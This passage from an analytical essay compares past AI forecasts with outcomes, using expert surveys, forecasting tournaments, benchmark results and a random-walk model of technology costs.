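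A collection of public statements also gives a skewed picture of what researchers believed. AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* reports that median dates from surveys are about a decade later than those from voluntary statements, presumably because people who expect AI soon have more reason to announce it. The dataset's six predictions from before 1980 were probably too early as a group. But the 1973 survey mentioned above covered about ten times as many people, and most of them correctly thought human-level AI was at least 50 years away. Armstrong and Sotala seem to have entered that whole survey as one prediction. The early field's reputation for wild optimism therefore comes largely from a few people who spoke in public.

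### Turing and Simon

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer would imitate a person in typed conversation so well that, after five minutes, an average questioner would "not have more than 70 per cent chance of making the right identification". No computer managed this by 2000, and Turing's date turned out to be about 25 years too early. In 2025 the researchers Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people question a human and a machine side by side for five minutes, and the questioners picked the language model GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time.

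Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, and Allen Newell said in a 1957 talk that "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", unless the rules barred it from competing. IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 30 years after their deadline. In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". Machines could not do this by 1985 and still can't.

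Simon and Newell also predicted that within ten years a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem". In 1996 an automated program proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since the 1930s, but mathematicians could reasonably disagree about whether it was important. AI clearly fulfilled the prediction in 2026, almost 60 years late. By then, as described below, most AI researchers were making the opposite mistake and expecting this ability to arrive later than it did.

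### Task milestones in the AI Impacts surveys

People remember these early predictions partly because they failed. The AI Impacts surveys are a fairer test, because the organisers fixed a list of tasks and collected predicted dates for all of them before anyone knew the outcomes. The table gives the median dates for eight of the tasks in two survey rounds. The first six outcomes come from grades Scott Alexander published in June 2023, and AI reached the last two milestones later.

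| Task | Median in 2016 | Median in 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | not by mid-2023 |
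| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021–22 | 2027 | not by mid-2023 |
| Match the top competitors in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2051 | 2027 | 2025 |
| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | by 2026 |

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander judged the 2016 forecasts "just right" overall. Of the 32 tasks, he counted six that the experts had predicted too early and six too late. They had been badly overconfident only about Angry Birds, which they had been 90% sure AI would master by then.

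That verdict depends heavily on how the tasks are graded. Alexander marks two tasks, transcribing accented speech and building a 3D model from a video, as already achieved in his table for 2016 but as unachieved in his table for 2022. Without them, AI beat the experts' dates on only four tasks. If a delay of half a year counts as late, the first table also has eight late or overdue tasks instead of six. Four early tasks against eight late or overdue ones would suggest the experts had been too optimistic.

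The most impressive correct prediction, the one about the history essay, depends on how one combines the survey answers. Alexander used the median answer, 2023. The original paper on the survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, combined the answers differently and gave 2026, which was three years too late.

June 2023 was also too early to grade the whole list fairly. For 15 of the 32 tasks, the 2016 median was exactly 2026, ten years after the survey, so those forecasts could already have proved too slow but not yet too fast. All six tasks on which Alexander found the experts too slow came from this group. The number of medians at exactly ten years also suggests that respondents were picking a round number.

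On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper argued in 2023 that language models had surprised most experts. They agreed that the 2016 forecasts were reasonably good on average, but said that progress had been slower than expected in games and robotics and faster in language and programming. Alexander's own table supports them. Five of the six tasks that came early involved language or code, and four of the five that were still overdue involved games or laundry. These errors cancel out in a simple count, so a forecast can look unbiased even when it is wrong about what AI will be good at.

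The 2022 round is much better evidence that AI progress surprised respondents. By the time Alexander checked, nine of its tasks had been achieved, all earlier than the median forecast. For eight of the nine, respondents had given less than a 10% chance of success that soon. Some tasks had already been achieved when the survey went out. For example, a poker program had beaten World Series of Poker champions in 2019, but the median respondent in 2022 expected this to happen in 2027.

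Respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask about something AI could already do. ChatGPT provides a cleaner test because it came out three months after the survey closed. Alexander's judges decided that it achieved five new milestones, which the experts had expected to take between four and ten years. The experts were not much better at predicting the order of the tasks than the dates. Their predicted order had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the order in which AI achieved them.

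Only about 6% of the 2022 respondents had also answered in 2016, but Alexander suggests that both groups answered in much the same way, putting tasks that sounded easy a few years away and tasks that sounded moderately hard five to ten years away, whatever the current year was. The predicted date for the median task moved by three years between the two rounds. It would have moved by six if respondents had always put each task the same number of years away, and not at all if they had kept to the same date. On this view, the 2016 group was lucky that the tasks it put five to ten years away really were about that far off.

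### A 28-year miss in mathematics

Between 2016 and 2022, respondents moved their forecasts for the Putnam mathematics competition 24 years earlier and those for journal-quality theorems 29 years earlier, the two largest shifts on the list. The shifts were in the right direction but too small. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, higher than any human entrant. Compared with the 2016 medians, the Putnam milestone came about 26 years early and journal-quality theorems about 40 years early.

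A later round added a harder item: solving a long-standing open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The researchers' date for this was 2050 in the 2023 round and, Todd reports, about 2054 in December 2024. As Platt's law would predict, the date moved about four years further away, even though AI had reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024.

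AI solved its first Millennium problem less than two years later. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, gives a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. The proof shows that a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force can, within a finite time, develop a *singularity*, a point where the equations stop giving finite values. OpenAI also published a version that a computer can check, written in the proof language Lean.

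The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI set its model to work on all six unsolved Millennium problems on 1 September. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher. As many as 10,000 copies of the model worked at once and exchanged 2.7 million messages. The Clay Mathematics Institute states the Navier-Stokes problem in four versions, and the model's proof settles the two that amount to showing that smooth solutions can fail.

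Some of the credit is in dispute. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, using OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools. Buckmaster said OpenAI began its effort only after hearing about their work, and asked whether the model had been trained on their sessions. OpenAI said neither its staff nor its agents had seen the work before it became public, but that it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

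The dispute affects how much the model can be said to have done without help, but it matters less for the survey milestone, which solving any long-standing open problem could satisfy. Todd notes that by October AI had solved hundreds more important open problems. The median date was therefore 28 years too late, whichever problem one chooses.

A few people did expect something like this. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted it in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027, partly because he thought that finding new ideas might be much harder than solving difficult problems with known answers. In 2020 the researcher Christian Szegedy noted that computers had overtaken people at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, and extrapolated that they would do so at proving theorems by 2030. According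 to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a lecture on AI in mathematics, listeners took this as a joke because it used only two data points, but it now looks conservative.

Szegedy's success is weak evidence that his method works, because many people extrapolate from two points and nobody collects the attempts that fail. It is better evidence that the experts' judgement was poor, since his crude extrapolation came much closer than their forecasts despite being made four years before their survey.

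The mathematics result does not justify making every date in the surveys earlier by a similar amount. Researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to solve a Millennium-type problem after reaching HLMI, but it solved one while it was still worse than people at many ordinary jobs. Part of their error must have been in judging how hard mathematics is compared with other work, and that part is not evidence about when AI will be able to wire a house.

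### Driverless cars and radiologists

Predictions about replacing drivers and doctors have mostly been too early. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million driverless taxis on the road in 2020. Tesla had none that year. It began carrying paying passengers in June 2025, in a small number of cars in Austin, each with an employee on board.

Other companies did better, but they still took longer than many people expected. Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said in September 2012 that one could count on one hand the years until "ordinary people can experience this". Google's car project, now called Waymo, let selected members of the public in Phoenix ride in its cars in 2017, but with an employee at the wheel. In October 2020 it opened rides there to the general public with nobody at the wheel. Brin's forecast of five years or less was right if the 2017 service counts,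 but three years too early if only driverless rides for the general public do. In 2026 driverless taxis are an ordinary paid service in parts of several American and Chinese cities, but people still drive nearly all cars. Respondents to the 2016 AI Impacts survey expected machines to be able to do a truck driver's job better and more cheaply by 2027, so that forecast is still open.

The best-known medical prediction came from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. In 2016 he said that "people should stop training radiologists now" because it was obvious that AI would do better than them within five years, or possibly ten. The website AI Forecast Ledger, which tracks public predictions, grades this one as missed in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). Hospitals now use AI to read many kinds of scan, and on some narrow tests it has matched specialists for years. But American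 radiology training programmes offered a record number of places in 2025, and hospitals were still short of staff. Hinton told *The New York Times* that year that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

In both driving and radiology, AI could demonstrate the central skill long before it could do the whole job. A car that drives well on almost every trip can still be too dangerous to sell, and a radiologist also examines patients, advises other doctors and takes responsibility for mistakes. In mathematics, by contrast, one correct proof out of thousands of attempts is enough, and a computer can identify it. This explains why experts could be too optimistic about driving and too pessimistic about theorems, though the explanation was found after the event. Phone banking fits it less well. The work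 is almost entirely talk, and experts in 2016 expected AI to match people at it by 2022, but Alexander did not count it as achieved a year later.

### How the choice of predictions affects the score

By early September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had settled five of the 11 predictions it tracked. Only the prediction that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. The four misses were Hinton's prediction and three about 2025. Musk had expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of that year, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei had expected it to write 90% of code, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had expected AI agents to join the workforce. Todd looked at forecasts covering much of the same period and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress, whereas this list alone would suggest that people exaggerate it.

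The two records differ largely because of what they include. The Ledger collects "the loudest public predictions", and a claim that AI will do something soon attracts far more attention than a claim that it won't. Researchers who put a Millennium problem 30 years away made no headlines, so their error would never appear on the list. The Ledger also grades each prediction as a hit or a miss, so an event that arrives six months after the deadline counts the same as one decades away, whereas Todd's comparison gives credit for being close.

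Loose wording makes predictions hard to compare or grade, even when nobody has chosen them for effect. In a series of interviews, AI researchers gave dates for machines "roughly as good as humans" at science and other work. AI Impacts notes that Pei Wang took this to mean a machine that processes information on roughly the same principles as a person, without necessarily having the same abilities. Nils Nilsson replied that human intelligence has so many sides that the question should be split into parts. An average of their dates, or a score that graded both against the same event, would have no clear meaning.

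People can disagree about whether a predicted event has happened even when the prediction is carefully worded. The AI Impacts tasks are fairly precise, and Alexander used three judges, yet his two tables contradict each other on speech transcription. He was also grading AI in general, and judges might disagree about whether a single system that does the task well in a laboratory is enough.

Most individual predictions are also hard to judge because they include no probability. Simon did not say how confident he was about chess, so nobody can tell whether he made a reasonable prediction that turned out wrong or was badly overconfident. Todd's 7% is more informative because it shows how surprised he should have been. In forecasting tournaments, participants give probabilities like this for many questions, and organizers set the grading rules before the outcomes are known.

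## Scored forecasts of AI progress since 2021

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, started an early forecasting contest in August 2021. On the platform Hypermind, 60 to 70 people predicted the best scores AI would reach on four benchmarks by the end of each June from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, a set of mathematics competition problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. When the contest began, AI could solve only 6.9% of the MATH problems. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025, and Steinhardt was surprised that they expected so much progress.

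By 30 June 2022 the record was 50.3%, so almost four years of expected progress had taken less than one. On MMLU the best score was 67.5%, against a forecast of 57.1%. Both results fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. On the other two benchmarks, AI was slightly better than expected at recognising actions in videos and slightly worse at classifying images altered to fool it.

The size of the MATH error is partly due to chance. Google published the record-setting model, Minerva, on the day the question closed. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had waited one more day, the forecasters would have looked a little too optimistic. Their forecast for the following year would still have been far off.

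The prizes averaged about $20 per person per question, so weak incentives may also have contributed. So may Hypermind's software, which limited how wide an interval people could give. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, to forecast the 2026 MATH score without that limit. The 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast.

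Some forecasters did much better in the second year. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) scored his own predictions, registered in July 2022. The MATH record in June 2023 was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU record was at the 66th. The public forecasting site Metaculus did about as well. Hypermind's participants missed badly on MMLU again, although they had an extra month of information and Steinhardt had said publicly that their median looked too low.

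One participant said that Hypermind showed the current record beside each question, which probably pulled uninformed forecasts down towards that record. The same person had skipped the MMLU question elsewhere because they knew GPT-4's score months before it was public. Accuracy on benchmark questions therefore depends partly on knowing about unreleased models.

The rules also affected the result, because the 69.6% excludes systems that could use a calculator. That August, a paper reported 84.3% for a version of GPT-4 that could run code. By early 2025 a model had scored above 97% on a 500-problem sample from MATH, compared with the original forecast of 52% for June 2025.

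### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), whose spending forecasts were used in the timelines model above, had 172 questions on many subjects. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 38 of them had resolved by mid-2025, including four about AI's performance on tests. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

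| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Each row favours the experts by between two and four to one. The four results are far from independent, because the same improvements in language models raised them all, so their combined weight is probably closer to that of one or two questions. If they were independent, they would together favour the experts by about 65 to one.

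The experts' advantage also disappeared when the institute counted all the resolved questions, not only those about AI. Superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and the difference was not statistically significant. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

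In both subjects, the experts expected more from the technology than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. The AI experts may have understood something that the generalists missed. Or specialists may tend to be optimistic about their own field, and AI happened to be the field where optimism turned out to be right. Four questions are too few to tell which explanation is correct.

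The institute also compared the participants with two formulas, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either formula. Many of the questions suited a formula because they were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The no-change formula would have done very badly at forecasting MATH, however. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change formula, but none that they beat the trend formula.

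### The 2025 survey

Around the end of 2024, the newsletter AI Digest asked its readers to forecast the year ahead, and 421 people took part. They were mostly early in their careers, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030, much earlier than most AI researchers expect it. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Respondents could add an 80% interval to each answer, and about a third did.

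| Measure | Level when asked | Median forecast | Result for 2025 | 80% intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
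| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% | 73.0% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, and much better than the XPT's. Epoch AI identified Cybench as the only real miss. OSWorld now looks like a second, because after writing its analysis Epoch AI revised the best score from 66.3% to 72.6%. Across all seven questions, a little over three-quarters of the intervals contained the true value, close to the 80% expected from calibrated forecasters.

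The near-perfect median on FrontierMath was partly luck. As *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* explains, OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was still open, and the best score jumped from 2% to about 24%. Forecasts made before the announcement were about 30 points too low, and those made afterwards were about 10 points too high. The overall median fell between the two and was almost exactly right.

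The reasons people gave are more useful than the averages. Many of those who underestimated Cybench scores had not extended the existing trend. They said the tasks were hard, or that companies would avoid publishing high scores that made their models look dangerous. Some respondents forecast RE-Bench scores above 1.82, the highest average that seemed theoretically possible, so they presumably had not looked at how the benchmark worked.

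The largest error was on revenue. Respondents believed unusually firmly in fast AI progress but still underestimated demand for the product, forecasting revenue of $16 billion. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date, but Epoch AI calculates that even from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion, the growth rates respondents had in mind would have given at most $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold in a year, and at that pace it would have passed the $16 billion forecast roughly five months early.

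### LEAP and the moving time horizon

In April and May 2026, LEAP asked its members to forecast the longest time horizon, at an 80% success rate, that any AI would reach by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

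Forecasters had therefore expected roughly one more doubling in eight months, and most of it appeared within three weeks. AI has since gone well past their medians. METR extended its set of tasks in a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. For the 80% success rate that LEAP asked about, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives a figure of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September. That is nearly eight times the experts' forecast for the end of the year, but it was converted from a broader index of AI ability, not measured by METR.

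Even people with excellent forecasting records struggled with this question. Ajeya Cotra, who came third of the 421 people in the 2025 survey, predicted in January 2026 that the 50% time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. The highest estimate for any model at the time was about five hours. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Less than two months after making her forecast, Cotra (2026) called it much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* and guessed that the time horizon in December would be over 100 hours.

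She may have abandoned the January forecast too soon. If the working week in Faisal's report is a 50% time horizon, as METR's headline figures usually are, the horizon is about 40 hours. That matches her original 80th percentile and is less than half of her revised guess. However, the new task set contains more open-ended work, so the figures from before and after November are not strictly comparable.

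One of LEAP's questions was about ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions about future events. The median superforecaster expected AI to beat the human score by 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems were probably level with superforecasters, though not clearly ahead. The forecast is unresolved, but 2028 now looks late. Superforecasters had objected that the test favours AI, because the human score comes from a single round in 2024 while developers can keep entering new systems. The institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

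The institute does not appear to have published an official accuracy report on LEAP. The fullest scoring so far comes from one of the panel's members.

### Todd's scorecard

In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of forecasts, many of them from LEAP, with what happened. By his account, superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts had done better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were the main group that had been too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd says someone would have done pretty well by taking what these leaders predicted for the next six months and expecting it to take six to 18 months.

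FrontierMath, described at the start, was his clearest case, and the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro was similar. Todd forecast a score of 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average for each group on the panel, and AI reached 53% a year earlier. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning at a combined rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and they passed $100 billion by July. The errors were smaller for everyday use. Most forecasters thought people would be using AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%.

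Todd attributes much of his error to often forecasting a rate halfway between two trends. In early 2025, nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or fall back to the older rate, and the faster trend continued. Cotra made a similar compromise in January 2026, adding only a few hours to what the long-run trend implied. Choosing a middle estimate is a sensible way to handle that uncertainty, but when many forecasters do it at once, their forecasts will all be too slow or all be too fast.

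The scorecard covers few questions. Todd made five formal forecasts. Three outcomes fell within his intervals, and in the other two cases progress was much faster than he predicted. Both misses were on benchmarks with answers a computer can check, where progress has been fastest. He mostly compares single numbers rather than whole probability distributions, so his comparison does not show whether any group was calibrated. He is also scoring a debate he took part in. In March 2025 he argued that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and critics accused him of believing company hype, so a finding that almost everyone was too cautious supports his position. But he also lists forecasts that make him look bad, including one of $225 billion for AI company revenue in 2026 that may prove too high.

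Todd rates *AI 2027* as one of the most accurate forecasts, although its forecasters graded it themselves. Lifland and Kokotajlo first estimated that AI was progressing at 65% of the scenario's pace, based on an average over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, and the median prediction was at 84%. By August 2026, sixteen months after publication, Lifland and colleagues put the pace at 70% to 90%, after dropping some of the oldest predictions from the calculation. That meant actual progress was roughly two to five months behind the scenario.

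The average includes errors in both directions. The scenario predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Its description of automated coding in early 2026 was close to what happened. Its prediction that China's government would merge the country's AI projects in mid-2026 has not come true, and the share of Americans who name AI as a major problem has hardly changed.

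In November, Lifland and colleagues revised their view of the pace again. They calculated that, if METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic is right, AI is speeding up research by as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. Actual progress can be behind the scenario on AI abilities and ahead of it on research speed, but not for long, because faster research should soon produce better AI. The estimate is hard to check. METR cautions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the evidence Anthropic withheld had several plausible interpretations.

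### Forecasts that were too fast

The best-known overestimate of AI's usefulness concerns programmers. In early 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. For each of 246 tasks, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. Economists had predicted that AI would cut the time needed by 39%, machine-learning experts had predicted 38%, and the developers expected 24%. Instead, the developers took about 20% longer when they could use AI (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*).

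The forecasters were wrong about the direction of the effect as well as its size. Afterwards, the developers still believed AI had saved them about 20% of their time. This is a reason to distrust the surveys of company staff that some timeline models now use, though a consistent exaggeration would distort estimates of the trend less than estimates of the level.

Lifland and colleagues report that developers in a larger METR trial, which began in August 2025, worked 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI. Becker and colleagues consider that result unreliable and probably too low. More and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, so the people who gained most from it were the most likely to be missing. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it could not properly measure working time for people who ran several AI agents at once.

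METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, avoids some of these problems by giving everyone AI and the same task, which was to speed up a program for training a model. People using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others did in eight hours with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times between two models released in the same year. The pilot can't be compared directly with the 2025 trial, because nobody worked without AI and there was only one task. But its result makes it more likely that the experts in 2025 were early rather than wrong about the direction. The 39% cut in time they predicted amounts to working 1.6 times as fast, which is less than the twofold speed-up that Kokotajlo estimated for engineers at AI companies in August 2026.

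Some people close to the field also expected too much of 2025. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had thought there were good arguments for very fast progress that year, with 50% time horizons reaching eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of just over two hours. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) concluded that progress had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, without any very large jumps. The best models passed eight hours some time between November 2025 and February 2026, so the fast case was about half a year early. It was not his central forecast, and it was wrong because it assumed a jump above the trend, whereas Todd and Cotra had expected less progress than the recent trend implied.

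Company leaders have a worse record on AI Forecast Ledger, which marks their predictions about 2025 as missed, than on Todd's scorecard. Todd allows six to 18 months for a six-month prediction, which means that events took one to three times as long as the leaders said. That ratio comes from products and abilities that were already in development when the leaders spoke, and nothing shows that it holds for AGI, which nobody yet knows how to build. In April 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues noted that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all expected AGI within five years. If the ratio did hold, that forecast would become a range from 2030 to 2040.

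### Abilities and effects

A common reading of this record is that people underestimate what AI will be able to do and overestimate how much difference it will make. This view comes partly from an analysis, published by Open Philanthropy, of a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes. Forecasters in the tournament underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated computing power, the number of research papers and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. The analyst warned that nobody else had thoroughly vetted the results.

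METR's first trial fits the pattern, as do the forecasts of public concern in the 2025 survey and *AI 2027*. Epoch AI quotes a sharper version of the idea from Patel, that models become more impressive at the speed predicted by people with short timelines, but more useful at the speed predicted by people with long ones.

Revenue is the main exception. The 2025 survey, LEAP's superforecasters and even *AI 2027* all underestimated it, and revenue is surely an effect of AI, since customers pay for something they expect to use. The 2025 survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which it did. Many respondents had doubted that a model could give real help to people without expertise.

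Most forecasters also did not overestimate the effects on jobs and growth. AI has had no large effect on GDP or total employment so far, and Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, had expected none by now. The minority who predicted a visible shock by 2026 were wrong. The economists whose forecasts appeared above expected only slightly faster growth even in the long run, so the results so far are consistent with their forecasts.

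The pattern holds up better if tasks are divided into tidy and untidy ones. Forecasters have underestimated progress on tests with checkable answers and overestimated it on work with vague goals or complicated surroundings. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two trials of judgement in METR's November update. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

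Naam makes the strongest version of this argument, using figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their own staff's work. At 80% reliability, Naam's reconstructed time horizon is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about nine minutes). Naam concludes that *AI 2027* and extensions of METR's trend badly overstate what AI can do. The gap supports METR's own warning against reading a benchmark horizon as a description of an ordinary working day. But it is a poor way to score the forecasts, because they were about METR's kind of task. Naam also discusses the objection that real requests may be impossible or badly explained, and a person would fail some of those too.

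Revenue can grow quickly even if AI is unreliable at messy work, because a tool that fails often can still be worth its price when a person checks the output and can easily try again. That would explain how forecasters could underestimate revenue and overestimate productivity in the same year, though nobody has tested this directly.

### Whose long-term dates to trust

Accurate short-term forecasters in the XPT did not agree about the long term. The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and found no significant relationship between accuracy and views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100. Those views concerned risk rather than when AI would arrive, and most of the resolved questions had nothing to do with AI.

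Epoch AI compared respondents to the 2025 survey who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The second group forecast the five benchmarks very slightly more accurately, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). Nine in ten respondents expected HLMI by 2040, so this mostly compared people who expected it in the 2020s with people who expected it in the 2030s. We can't infer from this how well someone who expects HLMI in 2080 would have done.

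The link might also be weak because forecasters disagree about how much benchmarks reveal about progress towards HLMI. Epoch AI points out that this was the main difference between Lifland, who had short timelines, and Erdil, who had long ones. Two such forecasters could make identical, correct forecasts for FrontierMath and still disagree about timelines. The recent record is evidence against a late date if the forecaster argued that AI would soon stop improving on tests, as many XPT participants in effect did, but it is only weak evidence against a late date based on the difficulty of untidy work.

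The XPT will provide more direct evidence in 2030, when its forecasts can be scored on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The result will favour the experts by nine to one if he has, but otherwise it will favour the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to one, which is almost no evidence for either group.

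## How well hardware trends have predicted themselves

The simplest forecast of a technology's cost is that it will keep falling at its recent average rate. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested that forecast on 53 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to milk and beer. They backtested it from almost every past year with enough data, producing 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

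### Costs as a random walk

Farmer and Lafond worked with the natural logarithm of each technology's cost, adjusted for inflation where possible. In their model it changes each year by a fixed amount plus a random shock:

log cost next year = log cost this year + drift + shock

The drift is negative when costs are falling, and larger shocks mean higher volatility. Statisticians call this model a *random walk with drift*. Earlier researchers had usually fitted a fixed trend line and treated each year's distance from it as temporary noise. In a random walk, a bad year for chip prices leaves every later year starting from a worse position, whereas a fixed trend line assumes that prices soon return to the line. Uncertainty therefore grows with the length of the forecast, even if the forecaster knows the drift exactly.

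The forecast from each starting date averaged the five most recent yearly changes to estimate the drift, then extended the latest cost at that rate. Five changes are very few, but a short window left more years for testing.

To compare milk with transistors, they divided each forecast error by the technology's estimated volatility and squared the result. If the model is right, and the forecaster has m yearly changes of data and looks τ years ahead, the average of these squared errors should be

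(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ inside the brackets comes from future shocks. Each year adds one more, and past data can't remove them. The τ²/m comes from error in estimating the drift. More data makes that error smaller, but the forecaster repeats it every year, so after τ years it is τ times as large. The fraction in front accounts for error in estimating the volatility, since a few quiet years can make a technology look steadier than it is. The fraction is 2 with five yearly changes and 1.12 with 20. The formula doesn't work with three or fewer.

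For a forecast five years ahead, the expression equals 20 with data on five yearly changes, 7 with data on 20, and 5 with unlimited data. Going from five yearly changes to 20 therefore helps much more than adding any amount of data beyond that.

### Typical errors for transistors and other technologies

The cost of a transistor had a drift of −0.50, which means it fell by about 39% a year, and a volatility of 0.24. With 20 yearly changes of data and a five-year horizon, the formula gives

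19/17 × (5 + 25/20) = 6.99

The square root is 2.64, and multiplying it by the volatility gives a typical error of 0.63 in the logarithm, which is a factor of 1.9 in either direction. Since the logarithm falls by 0.50 a year, this error is equivalent to about 1.3 years of decline. Over the five years, a forecaster would have expected the cost to fall to about a twelfth of its starting level.

The table shows the same calculation for other technologies, using Farmer and Lafond's estimates of drift and volatility and assuming 20 observed yearly changes for each.

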